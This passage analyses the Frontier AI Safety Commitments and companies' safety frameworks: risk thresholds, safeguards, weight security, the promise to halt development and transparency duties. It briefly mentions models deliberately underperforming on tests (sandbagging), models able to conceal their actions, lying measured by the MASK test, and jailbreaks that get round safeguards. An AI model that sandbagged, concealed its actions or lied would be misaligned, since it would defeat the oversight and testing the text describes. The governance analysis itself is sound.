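The companies' frameworks include an example, or a near-example, of each kind of threshold named in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' text.

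#### Capability

Most companies define thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches G42's threshold for biological threats if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. It reaches the threshold for cyberattacks if it can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage.

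Outsiders can test for capabilities, at least once a model is public, and compare the results with other models'. Deciding when a model's help becomes significant is harder, and depends partly on the baseline, which varies between companies. OpenAI's baseline for the help a model gives novices is the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Amazon, in the framework that METR quotes, counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If those tools include rivals' chatbots, Amazon's threshold rises whenever a rival releases a better one, so a model that would have crossed it one year could fall below it the next.

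Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to define one precisely. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the change.

Anthropic measures this progress by multiplying gains in computing power by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a year normally brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three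 generations of models.

These details make the threshold much clearer than a phrase such as "dramatic acceleration", but only Anthropic has most of the data needed to apply it. The company revised the definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that it has been hard to apply. The July revision clarified that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

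#### Estimated risk

A threshold of this kind would state how likely and how large a harm could be before it became intolerable. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons comes closest. It covers a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths amounts to ten expected deaths.

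Estimated risk is the most direct measure, since capabilities matter mainly because of the harm they could lead to, but it is also the hardest to check. Google DeepMind states its threshold without a number, and an outsider could not reproduce the estimate without knowing the company's assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four risk categories but still describes its levels mainly by what a model can do.

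#### Safeguards

Some thresholds measure how well a model's protections work. The clearest example is in the framework that xAI (2025) published in August. According to METR, xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that the company had developed with SecureBio.

A percentage is easy to compare with a test result if the company publishes the result. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, pointed out that xAI had not said whether it met the limit or whether the limit applied to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. The limit also offers less protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

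xAI also set a limit on dishonesty. A system had to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure. When xAI assessed Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, it wrote that the MASK results were not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The blog post objected that the limit had no exception for particular uses. Critics could make this objection only because xAI had published a number and applied it to every deployment.

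The company has since replaced that document. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) groups the behaviours it evaluates into vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both harmful and harmless uses.

#### Deployment context

A threshold can also depend on how people use a model. Anthropic has one for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. The same model could fall below this threshold as a public chatbot and above it as an agent that writes much of a company's code. Anthropic expects the risk from such systems to arise first inside major AI companies. Outsiders can see how a company sells its model, but rarely what access the model has inside the company.

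The Korean company Naver takes a system's purpose into account. Under the framework METR quotes, Naver deploys systems only if their safeguards have proved effective. Some systems may have a special purpose and require safety guardrails, and the company should not deploy those. This rule could be easier to check than one about hidden abilities, because an outsider can often tell what a product is for, but it is only as clear as the definition of a special purpose.

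### Monitoring how close a model is

Companies test at intervals, so a model could cross a threshold between two assessments. Google DeepMind therefore sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. When a model reaches one, the company examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. It can also move the alert threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable. Moving a threshold that a model has just reached can be sensible calibration or a way to avoid acting, so the company's reasons are worth checking.

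OpenAI had to make such a judgement in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier models no higher than "High", one level below.

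The company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It began pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. Its Frontier Governance Framework explains that some tests can show that a model has not reached a given level, but a high score does not prove that it has. The company makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence. This is cautious, and it is how monitoring under Commitment II should work. However, the announcement contained no test scores, so outsiders could not check OpenAI's conclusion.

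Other companies also avoid tying a threshold to particular tests. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations for every frontier model. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024, because they could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and now bases its case on all the evidence. The Commitments allow this, since companies must set thresholds in advance but do not have to name the tests. The drawback is that a company can choose its tests after seeing what a model can do.

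### Planning mitigations (Commitment III)

Commitment III requires companies only to "articulate" a mitigation plan that covers both safety and security, while Commitments IV and VI require them to follow it. The text gives two examples of mitigations, changing how a system behaves and protecting unreleased model weights with "robust" controls, but does not define how strong those controls must be.

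Under Commitment III, a company sets out how it will identify its mitigations, but it does not have to list every measure in advance. Google DeepMind, for example, may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific mitigations, because it cannot always predict what will suit models beyond the current frontier. In the procedure it describes, staff develop safeguards, test them and estimate the residual risk, and an internal body decides whether the model can go ahead. For the most serious thresholds, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for its planned use.

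#### Safeguards on behaviour

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe measures against misuse of a released model. These commonly include training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its output. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company also chooses how to measure each safeguard's performance and what level the safeguard must reach. Without such a level, a company could claim to have a safeguard even if people got round it easily.

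For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to screen requests and answers with filters at least as robust as its initial "Constitutional Classifiers". It also promises red-teaming, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and special access rules for trusted users. The company can replace any of these measures if the overall protection stays at least as strong, but it must report changes in its Risk Reports. If those reports contain comparable test results, readers can check whether the protections have weakened.

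#### Security of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so the safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. Google DeepMind uses a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. DeepMind recommends a level it calls "2+" for its three misuse thresholds, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Level 3 applies to models that have substantially accelerated AI progress. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, DeepMind recommends level 4 but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt that level.

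G42 has four security levels of its own, but its descriptions of the top two are so similar that a reader cannot tell what it would do differently at the highest level. According to METR, both require security strong enough to resist concerted theft attempts supported by state programmes. The level 3 description also mentions the theft of algorithmic secrets, which the level 4 description leaves out.

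Some companies describe specific security controls. OpenAI encrypts its weights, requires several people to approve access and keeps detailed logs. Amazon names the encryption standard it uses and requires staff to log in with physical security keys. These details give auditors something to inspect, unlike a general claim of strong security. But the public cannot confirm that the controls work, and companies have good reason not to publish everything about them.

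Commitment III mentions security only for *unreleased* weights. Companies that publish their weights, as Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute have done, give up that protection, so the important mitigation for them is deciding whether to release the weights at all. A framework should explain how the company tests a model that outsiders can modify. METR quotes OpenAI's general rule that if the company intends to release a model's weights, testers should retrain the model the way an attacker could.

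A company's plan can also fall short of what the company considers necessary. Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, it plans to extend its current protections to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security at roughly RAND's level 4, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone and without conditions. Anthropic is candid about this difference, but under Commitment III each company agreed to explain how it will keep the risks of its own models within its thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

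### Continued investment (Commitment V)

Commitment V requires continued investment but sets no sum, share of revenue or number of staff, so a breach would be harder to prove than for the other three commitments. It is more definite in saying that companies should have a process for checking whether their mitigations remain adequate, and that they "will" contribute to and take into account emerging best practice, international standards and science.

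A company can give evidence of investment by publishing goals that outsiders can check later. Under its policy, Anthropic maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap with targets for security, safeguards and alignment, and promises to report whether it has met them. The company calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, but it keeps old roadmaps online, so readers can see if it has lowered a target. It plans, for example, to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programme combined.

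Other companies list the gaps in their own methods. In the Preparedness Framework that METR quotes, OpenAI names several areas that need more research before it can set thresholds, including "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. xAI wrote in 2025 that it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. Readers can check later versions of these documents to see whether the companies closed the gaps.

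Reviews of the framework are weaker evidence, because a company can review a document without spending much on the science behind it. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and the Microsoft framework in METR's comparison requires a discussion of possible improvements every six months. Microsoft made its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) deliberately flexible and expects to revise it significantly as the science advances. In an earlier version, Microsoft acknowledged that new research might lead it to remove existing requirements as well as add new ones.

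### How common these practices are

METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each of several common elements. The table shows those counts alongside the commitments they relate to.

| Commitment | Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | When or how often to evaluate models | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| I | Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
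| II | Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| III | Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | None |
| III | Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| V | Plans to update the framework | 12 | None |

Almost all the companies had safeguards and security measures, probably in part because ordinary software companies already need them. Fewer planned to draw out a model's full capabilities, although test results are hard to interpret otherwise. A company without a capability threshold has not necessarily broken Commitment II, which allows other kinds of threshold, but the reader then has to check whether it set one of those.

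The counts show whether an element is present, sometimes on a loose reading of what qualifies. METR includes xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, but the two numerical limits it quotes from xAI measure how often a model answers restricted questions and how often it lies, not what the model is capable of.

The frameworks also differed in the dangers they covered. According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve addressed biological weapons in some form. Cohere, the exception, focused on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination. These harms are serious, but a framework built around them is a poor fit for a pledge about severe risks from the most capable models. Anthropic was still investigating whether to set a threshold for cyberattacks, and none of the four main thresholds in its July 2026 policy covers them. A month after that policy, OpenAI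 restricted work on Astra because of its own cyber threshold.

In March 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tried to encourage more consistency by publishing *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The paper summarised what companies, governments and researchers then thought an effective framework should contain, under the headings of risk assessment, mitigation and governance. It was guidance, and the Commitments do not oblige signatories to adopt any particular practice from it. But under Commitment V, companies promised to take emerging best practice into account, so a company that departs from a widely shared practice should be able to explain why.

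## The promise not to develop or deploy

Commitment IV has three sentences. The first commits companies to setting out the processes "they intend to follow" if a model poses risks that meet or exceed their thresholds. The second gives the condition for continuing with such a model. The third commits companies, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigations can bring its risks under the company's thresholds.

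The first two sentences of Commitment IV concern procedures, while the third is a direct promise about conduct. A company can therefore fail the commitment by publishing a framework with no procedure for a model that reaches a threshold, even if it never builds such a model. It breaks the promise to halt only if it develops or deploys a model whose risks it cannot reduce below the threshold.

### When a company may go ahead

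Under the second sentence, a company should "further develop and deploy" a model only if it assesses that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". This rule will probably apply more often than the promise to halt, because it covers every model that reaches a threshold, including those that safeguards could make acceptable.

To follow the rule, a company has to forecast how much risk will remain after its mitigations, before it takes the next step in training or release. It can proceed only if it finds that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If tests leave it unsure, it should wait. OpenAI acted on similar uncertainty when it restricted work on Astra.

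The weak point in the promise is the word "assess". Commitment I lists what a risk assessment should consider, but nobody outside the company has to confirm the result, so a company that tests badly and concludes in good faith that the risk is low may still develop or deploy the model. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that existing evaluations of AI models are easy to manipulate, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. They wanted regulators to have the power to block unsafe releases, as regulators of medicines do.

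### The promise, phrase by phrase

"In the extreme" could describe the response, which would make halting the last and most drastic step in a series that begins with extra safeguards. It could also describe the circumstances, in which case the promise would cover only extreme cases, and a company could release a model whose risks were slightly above a threshold. The first reading fits the text better because a threshold already marks the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and the words after "if" state the condition in full. A company that relied on the second reading would have to argue that a risk it had called intolerable was not extreme.

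The promise covers both development and deployment, so a company that withholds a model from customers but keeps training it has not kept the promise. This matters because a model can cause harm before release if it is stolen or used internally.

The Commitments do not define "develop" or "deploy". Taken literally, a ban on developing a model would stop a company from retraining it to make it safer, which would defeat the purpose. A more sensible reading bars work that makes the model more capable or more widely available. It is less clear whether the promise covers use by the company's own staff. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zach Stein-Perlman regretted that the text did not address internal deployment, since much of the risk might come from companies using AI to develop more AI.

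The words "at all" rule out even a partial release, such as one to a few trusted customers, if the risk would still be too high. But restricting access is itself a mitigation, so the company may go ahead with a restricted version if the restriction brings the risk below the threshold. The words "a model or system" also limit the promise to one product at a time, so a company that halts one model can start training another the same day if its assessment allows. This is narrower than a general pause on more powerful models, which Anthropic's 2023 policy implicitly required in some circumstances.

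A safeguard might exist but be expensive, take a year to build, or make the product too slow to sell. Whether or not such a safeguard counts as one that "cannot be applied", the company is not excused. If it counts as possible, the rule on residual risk requires the company to apply it before going ahead. If it counts as impossible and no other safeguard is sufficient, the promise to halt applies.

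A company can consider cost earlier, when it sets its threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the cost of mitigations among the trade-offs in deciding how much risk to accept, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these.

"Below the thresholds" clearly rules out a risk exactly equal to the threshold. The phrase is harder to apply to the thresholds most companies use, which describe what a model can do, because filters and monitoring do not remove an ability. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, a filter reduces the number of people who can use that ability, but the model still has it. A company with capability thresholds therefore needs a second standard for how strong its safeguards must be or how much risk may remain.

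Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. They recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. If a framework has capability thresholds but no standard for safeguards, outsiders cannot tell when the company would have to halt.

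### What the text settles and what it leaves open

The company sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. It should seek advice on the threshold, but nobody else has to approve it. British officials still treated this arrangement as open to debate after Seoul. In the call for papers for the AI Security Institute's November 2024 *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, organisers asked who should set thresholds and how anyone could assess whether safeguards were adequate.

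The text contains no exception for what competitors do, so a company cannot excuse a breach by pointing out that a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. It can, however, consider rivals' models when it sets its threshold, for example by counting only the harm its own model would add to what is already possible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies and found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's that allowed the companies to consider rivals' practices. Meta's commitment to stop applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

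It is less clear whether training already under way must stop. "At all" suggests a decision before training begins, but "further develop" in the preceding sentence suggests the rule also covers a partly trained model. The case for stopping is stronger. A company that finished a run just because it had already started would be developing the model further without the required assessment. In practice, the company may not discover the problem in time, because it has to assess a model during training only "as appropriate". Unlike the UK Government's 2023 paper on safety processes, the Seoul text does not mention training runs.

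A company may also discover after release that a model's risks are too high, perhaps because users have found a way round its safeguards. The promise then requires the company to withdraw the model only if "deploy" covers continuing to run it for customers as well as releasing it. "Further develop and deploy" at least implies that the company should not extend the model to new products or users. Neither interpretation of "deploy" helps once a model's weights are public, because the company can no longer withdraw them. The UK Government had earlier given more practical advice, suggesting that companies prepare to reduce access to released models, warn customers that this could happen, and plan how to limit the disruption.

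When a finished model fails the test before release, the company may have stopped developing it, but the weights still exist, and the Commitments do not require the company to delete them. According to the same British advice, merely possessing some models could be dangerous if a company could not protect them from theft.

The promise also does not require a company to notify anyone that a model has reached a threshold, or that the company has halted work or decided to continue. The general transparency duties in Commitment VII apply, but they have exceptions and set no deadline. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell whether a company has halted a dangerous model, continued with it, or never built one.

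### How officials and journalists described it

The UK Government's press release quoted the central words of the promise accurately but paraphrased it loosely elsewhere. Its opening summary said companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", omitting the thresholds, which are the only measure of what is sufficient. Further down, it changed "in the extreme" to "in the most extreme circumstances", which favours the narrower reading. It also said the frameworks would set out how companies would ensure that thresholds "are not surpassed", although Commitment IV is largely about what to do when a model has surpassed one.

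Some journalists used more dramatic language. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* described companies "pulling the plug" and having to "hit the kill switch". Fortune's *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024) also used the term "kill switch". A kill switch turns off a running system. The companies' promise was about whether to build or release a model, and the text does not clearly require them to turn off anything already in use.

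Sloan and ITPro also left the condition about mitigations out of their summaries, although both quoted the full sentence. They wrote that companies would stop development once a model passed the thresholds. By that account, any company that released a model beyond a threshold broke its word, but under the actual text it may have kept its word by adding strong enough safeguards.

The promise to halt refers to thresholds that each company sets for itself, but other reports gave the impression that the companies would share one set. Infosecurity Magazine referred to "agreed-upon thresholds", and The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), a report from the news agency AFP, stated that the thresholds would be defined before the next summit.

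*Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, understated the promise by listing "potentially halting development or deployment" among the commitments. The text of the commitments does not qualify the promise with "potentially" once the condition is met.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model will lead to a mass-casualty event. It estimates that its new model would pose a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 without safeguards, ten times the threshold. For simplicity, assume that all the risk comes from misuse and falls in proportion to the share of misuse that the safeguards stop.

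The company first expects its safeguards to stop 95% of misuse. That would leave a residual risk of 1 in 20,000 (1/1,000 × 0.05), so the company may proceed. Testing then shows that the safeguards stop only 80%, which leaves a risk of 1 in 5,000. That is twice the threshold, so the company must add mitigations or stop. Safeguards that stopped exactly 90% would leave a risk of 1 in 10,000, which still fails because the risk has to be *below* the threshold.

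If the company then raises its threshold to 1 in 4,000, the same model passes with the same safeguards, because its residual risk of 1 in 5,000 is below the new threshold.

| Situation | Risk without safeguards | Misuse stopped | Residual risk | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work as expected | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | May proceed |
| Tests show they are weaker | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Add mitigations or stop |
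| Company raises the threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 4,000 | May proceed |
| Company lowers its risk estimate instead | 1 in 2,500 | 80% | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 10,000 | May proceed |

One objection to raising the threshold at this point is that the first sentence of Commitment IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds, and a limit that a company chooses after seeing the test results is hardly pre-defined for that model. The company could reply that the revision clause lets it change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. The Commitments do not specify which version of a threshold applies to a model that the company has already tested.

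In the last row, the company passes by keeping its threshold but lowering its estimate of the risk without safeguards to 1 in 2,500, perhaps because it now thinks fewer people would attempt an attack. The new estimate may be more accurate, but Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A new estimate is also less visible than a new threshold because the framework does not change.

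The example also shows that a threshold applied to each model separately does not limit the total risk. If each of the twenty signatories released one model with a yearly chance of causing a mass-casualty event just under 1 in 10,000, the combined yearly chance would be nearly 1 in 500.

According to Koessler and colleagues, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public in the British nuclear industry is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The company in the example accepts the same 1 in 10,000 probability for an event that would kill many people.

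Real frameworks rarely allow such a calculation. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies defined its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not say how likely such harm could be before it became unacceptable.

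### How much the promise binds

In his statement for the UK Government, Bengio particularly welcomed the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe. The commitment's wording largely supports his description. It covers development as well as release and has no end date, so it lasts until the company can reduce the risk. However, the company's own thresholds determine what counts as extreme and what counts as safe.

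Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was excited that companies had agreed to set "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation. Her statement was mainly about these thresholds and did not mention halting. She also considered international agreement on red lines vital, but under the Commitments each company draws its own. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher quoted in the same release, wanted thresholds to be interoperable so that companies would protect one another's users as well as their own. The Commitments do not require this.

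Zhang and colleagues go further and call the promise a "strong pre-commitment" that ensures prevention comes before commercial pressure. They have good grounds for calling it strong, since the text makes no allowance for lost revenue, delays or sunk costs. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance can also help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, a real danger once a company has spent heavily on a model. But "ensures" is too strong, because the company can still raise the limit or lower its estimate of the risk.

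The critics focused on enforcement and vagueness. The Center for AI Safety argued that companies could violate such policies without serious consequences and that profit motives could erode them. Sloan pointed out that the agreement defined no specific thresholds. Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop told Infosecurity Magazine that the agreement felt like "a classic case of empty promises" and complained about vague principles such as "secure, trustworthy, ethical".

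Moles's complaint does not fit Commitment IV well. The commitment's consequence is concrete, because a company either develops and deploys a model or it does not, but the threshold that triggers it is vague. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter also objected in a comment that breaking a voluntary promise harms the company. The company can look untrustworthy to employees and regulators, and it may face legal claims for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. These harms are real, but they arise mainly when someone can show that the company broke its promise, which is difficult if the threshold is vague.

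The objection that companies define their own terms is more serious. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Commitments leave that decision to the companies, and there is no agreed figure to check it against. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still listed decisions about risk acceptance and deployment as unresolved.

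Companies still do not have complete freedom over the terms. Commitment II calls for an explanation of each threshold, so a company that set an absurdly high limit would have to defend it in public. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit also makes any later weakening visible. But few companies have set a limit precise enough for this to work. All twelve companies in the Stelling study scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

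To prove that a company broke the promise, an outsider would need to know which threshold applied at the time, how much risk remained after mitigations, and whether the company continued to develop or deploy the model. The threshold should be in the published framework, and a public release is easy to see, but usually only the company knows the residual risk and whether training continued. The clearest case would be a company that released a model after publishing its own finding that the risk was still above the threshold, but companies have little reason to publish such a finding.

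## Accountability, transparency and the right to revise

Outsiders can check the promise to halt only if companies disclose enough about their models and decisions. Commitment VI covers responsibility inside the company, Commitment VII covers what the company publishes, and Commitment VIII covers what it explains about the role of outsiders. None of the three has a deadline. The revision clause in the preamble makes companies even harder to judge, because it allows them to change their approach without making clear how far they can go.

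### Internal governance (Commitment VI)

In Commitment VI, companies promise to "adhere" to Commitments I to V, including by developing and "continuously reviewing" internal governance frameworks and by assigning roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources". A company that broke the promise to halt would therefore also break Commitment VI, even if it had organised its safety staff well.

Commitment VI requires a company to assign responsibility for the work, so admitting that nobody has been assigned it does not meet the commitment. Good evidence would be a named person or committee with the power to stop a release, a description of whom they answer to, and dated records of reviews. Resources are harder to judge. A company could publish the number of people who test its models, or the share of its computing power they can use, but the Commitments don't define how much is sufficient.

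Stelling and colleagues made risk governance one of the four parts of their assessment, which used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, expects less of companies. Its *Issue Brief* says that a framework "may" list the measures that ensure a company complies with it, if this is feasible and other documents do not already cover them. Readers should therefore look beyond a company's framework before concluding that it has broken Commitment VI.

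Six signatories agreed to more specific steps in the White House accord of September 2026, a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the deadlines they set in December. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

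These pledges are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. But all six companies had already promised in Commitment VI to assign roles and resources. A company that has a monitoring team can name it, while one that has to create a team in December 2026 will struggle to show that it met Commitment VI before then.

### Public disclosure (Commitment VII)

Commitment VII calls for "public transparency on the implementation" of Commitments I to VI. A company therefore has to report what it did, including which assessments it ran, whether a model reached a threshold and which mitigations it applied. A safety framework alone is not enough, because it describes what the company plans to do. A company that truthfully reported having run no assessments would meet Commitment VII on that point but would still have broken Commitment I.

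Companies can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The words "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" follow both exceptions, and it is unclear whether they limit both. If they do, a company has to weigh every omission against the benefit to society of publishing. If they limit only the commercial exception, any increase in risk is enough to justify withholding information. Under either interpretation, a company cannot withhold something just because it is commercially sensitive.

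The company does this weighing itself and does not have to say that it has withheld anything. A note of what it withheld, and why, would be good evidence that it took the exceptions seriously.

Companies "should" still share the withheld details, "as appropriate", with trusted actors such as their home government or a body it appoints. The public can rarely see whether this happens. De Mooy (2026) explained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a June 2026 US executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for giving the government access to models up to thirty days before release. Access to a model lets officials test it, but they would still need the company's records to know how the company assessed the risks and why it went ahead.

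California and New York now require transparency reports that include assessments of a model's risks, according to Third Way, an American think tank. Reports that companies publish under these laws can also serve as evidence for Commitment VII.

### The role of outsiders (Commitment VIII)

Under Commitment VIII, a company explains how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows the framework. The outsiders could be governments, civil society groups, academics or members of the public.

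Commitment VIII only requires companies to explain any outside involvement in these activities, so the Montreal AI Ethics Institute overstated it when it summarised the commitment as a requirement that outsiders "should be engaged". A company could meet it in full by writing that nobody outside the company is involved, but would not meet it by staying silent, even if it worked with dozens of outside testers. Reporting no outside involvement could still be awkward under Commitment I, under which companies are to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

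The text does not specify whether a company must give a new explanation for each model, name the outsiders or publish the explanation by a certain date. It also does not require the company to make the explanation public, although the heading above it calls for companies to be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments".

### Two readings of the revision clause

The preamble allows companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII) to meeting Outcomes 1, 2 and 3" to change because the state of the science is evolving. Companies that change their approaches must publish and explain the change.

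On the narrow reading, "approaches" means a company's own methods, such as its tests, thresholds and safeguards, and the commitments stay as they are. This reading fits the reference to science, since research can show that a test misses something or a safeguard fails, but can hardly show that a company should stop setting thresholds. It also fits the wording of Commitment IV, where companies "commit" not to develop or deploy certain models, which sounds like a promise rather than a method.

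The broad reading relies on the words in brackets. Paragraphs I to VIII contain only the commitments, not descriptions of any company's tests or safeguards. If the approaches "detailed" there are the ones that may evolve, then the commitments themselves may evolve and only the three Outcomes are fixed.

| Change, published with reasons | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every six months instead of every three | Allowed | Allowed |
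| Raising a threshold for future models | Allowed if it still marks an intolerable risk | Allowed if the company still manages risks effectively |
| No longer setting thresholds | Not allowed | Allowed if the company still manages risks effectively |
| No longer explaining the role of outsiders | Not allowed | Allowed if the company is still "appropriately transparent" |
| Withdrawing the safety framework altogether | Not allowed | Not allowed |

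The last row is the same under both readings because the duty to publish a framework is in the preamble, outside paragraphs I to VIII. The eight best practices are also in the preamble, so the choice of reading doesn't affect them either.

The grammar supports the broad reading, but the narrow one makes better sense of the document as a whole. Under the broad reading, a company could have agreed to eight detailed commitments on 21 May 2024 and replaced most of them the next day with a public explanation. The difference matters most when a company weakens its promise to halt.

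Under both readings, a company must disclose changes to its framework but does not need to give advance notice or get anyone's approval. The text does not limit the reasons a company can give, although competition from rivals fits poorly with its reference to science. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies decide beforehand how they will update their frameworks, including any events that would trigger an update and any special approvals required.

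A company can also depart from its framework without revising it. xAI did this in 2025 when it exempted Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, from its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the model scored 71.9%. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI gave a reason for releasing the programming model, but the revision clause covers changes of approach, and xAI had made an exception to a rule that it kept, so it should have rewritten the rule first if it wanted to rely on the clause.

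### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 29 August 2025, a cross-party group of British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time. The campaign group PauseAI UK published their open letter to the company's chief executive, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The press reported 60 signatories, and the online version lists 63, including MPs, peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

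The complaint was mainly about a late model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) had raised the problem in April in a Fortune article, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Most of the dates below come from that article, TIME's report on the letter, and PauseAI's background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

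| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google released the model, labelled "experimental", without a safety report |
| 2 April | 8 | Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | 22 | Google published a short model card that did not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | 34 | Google published a 17-page update with test results and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
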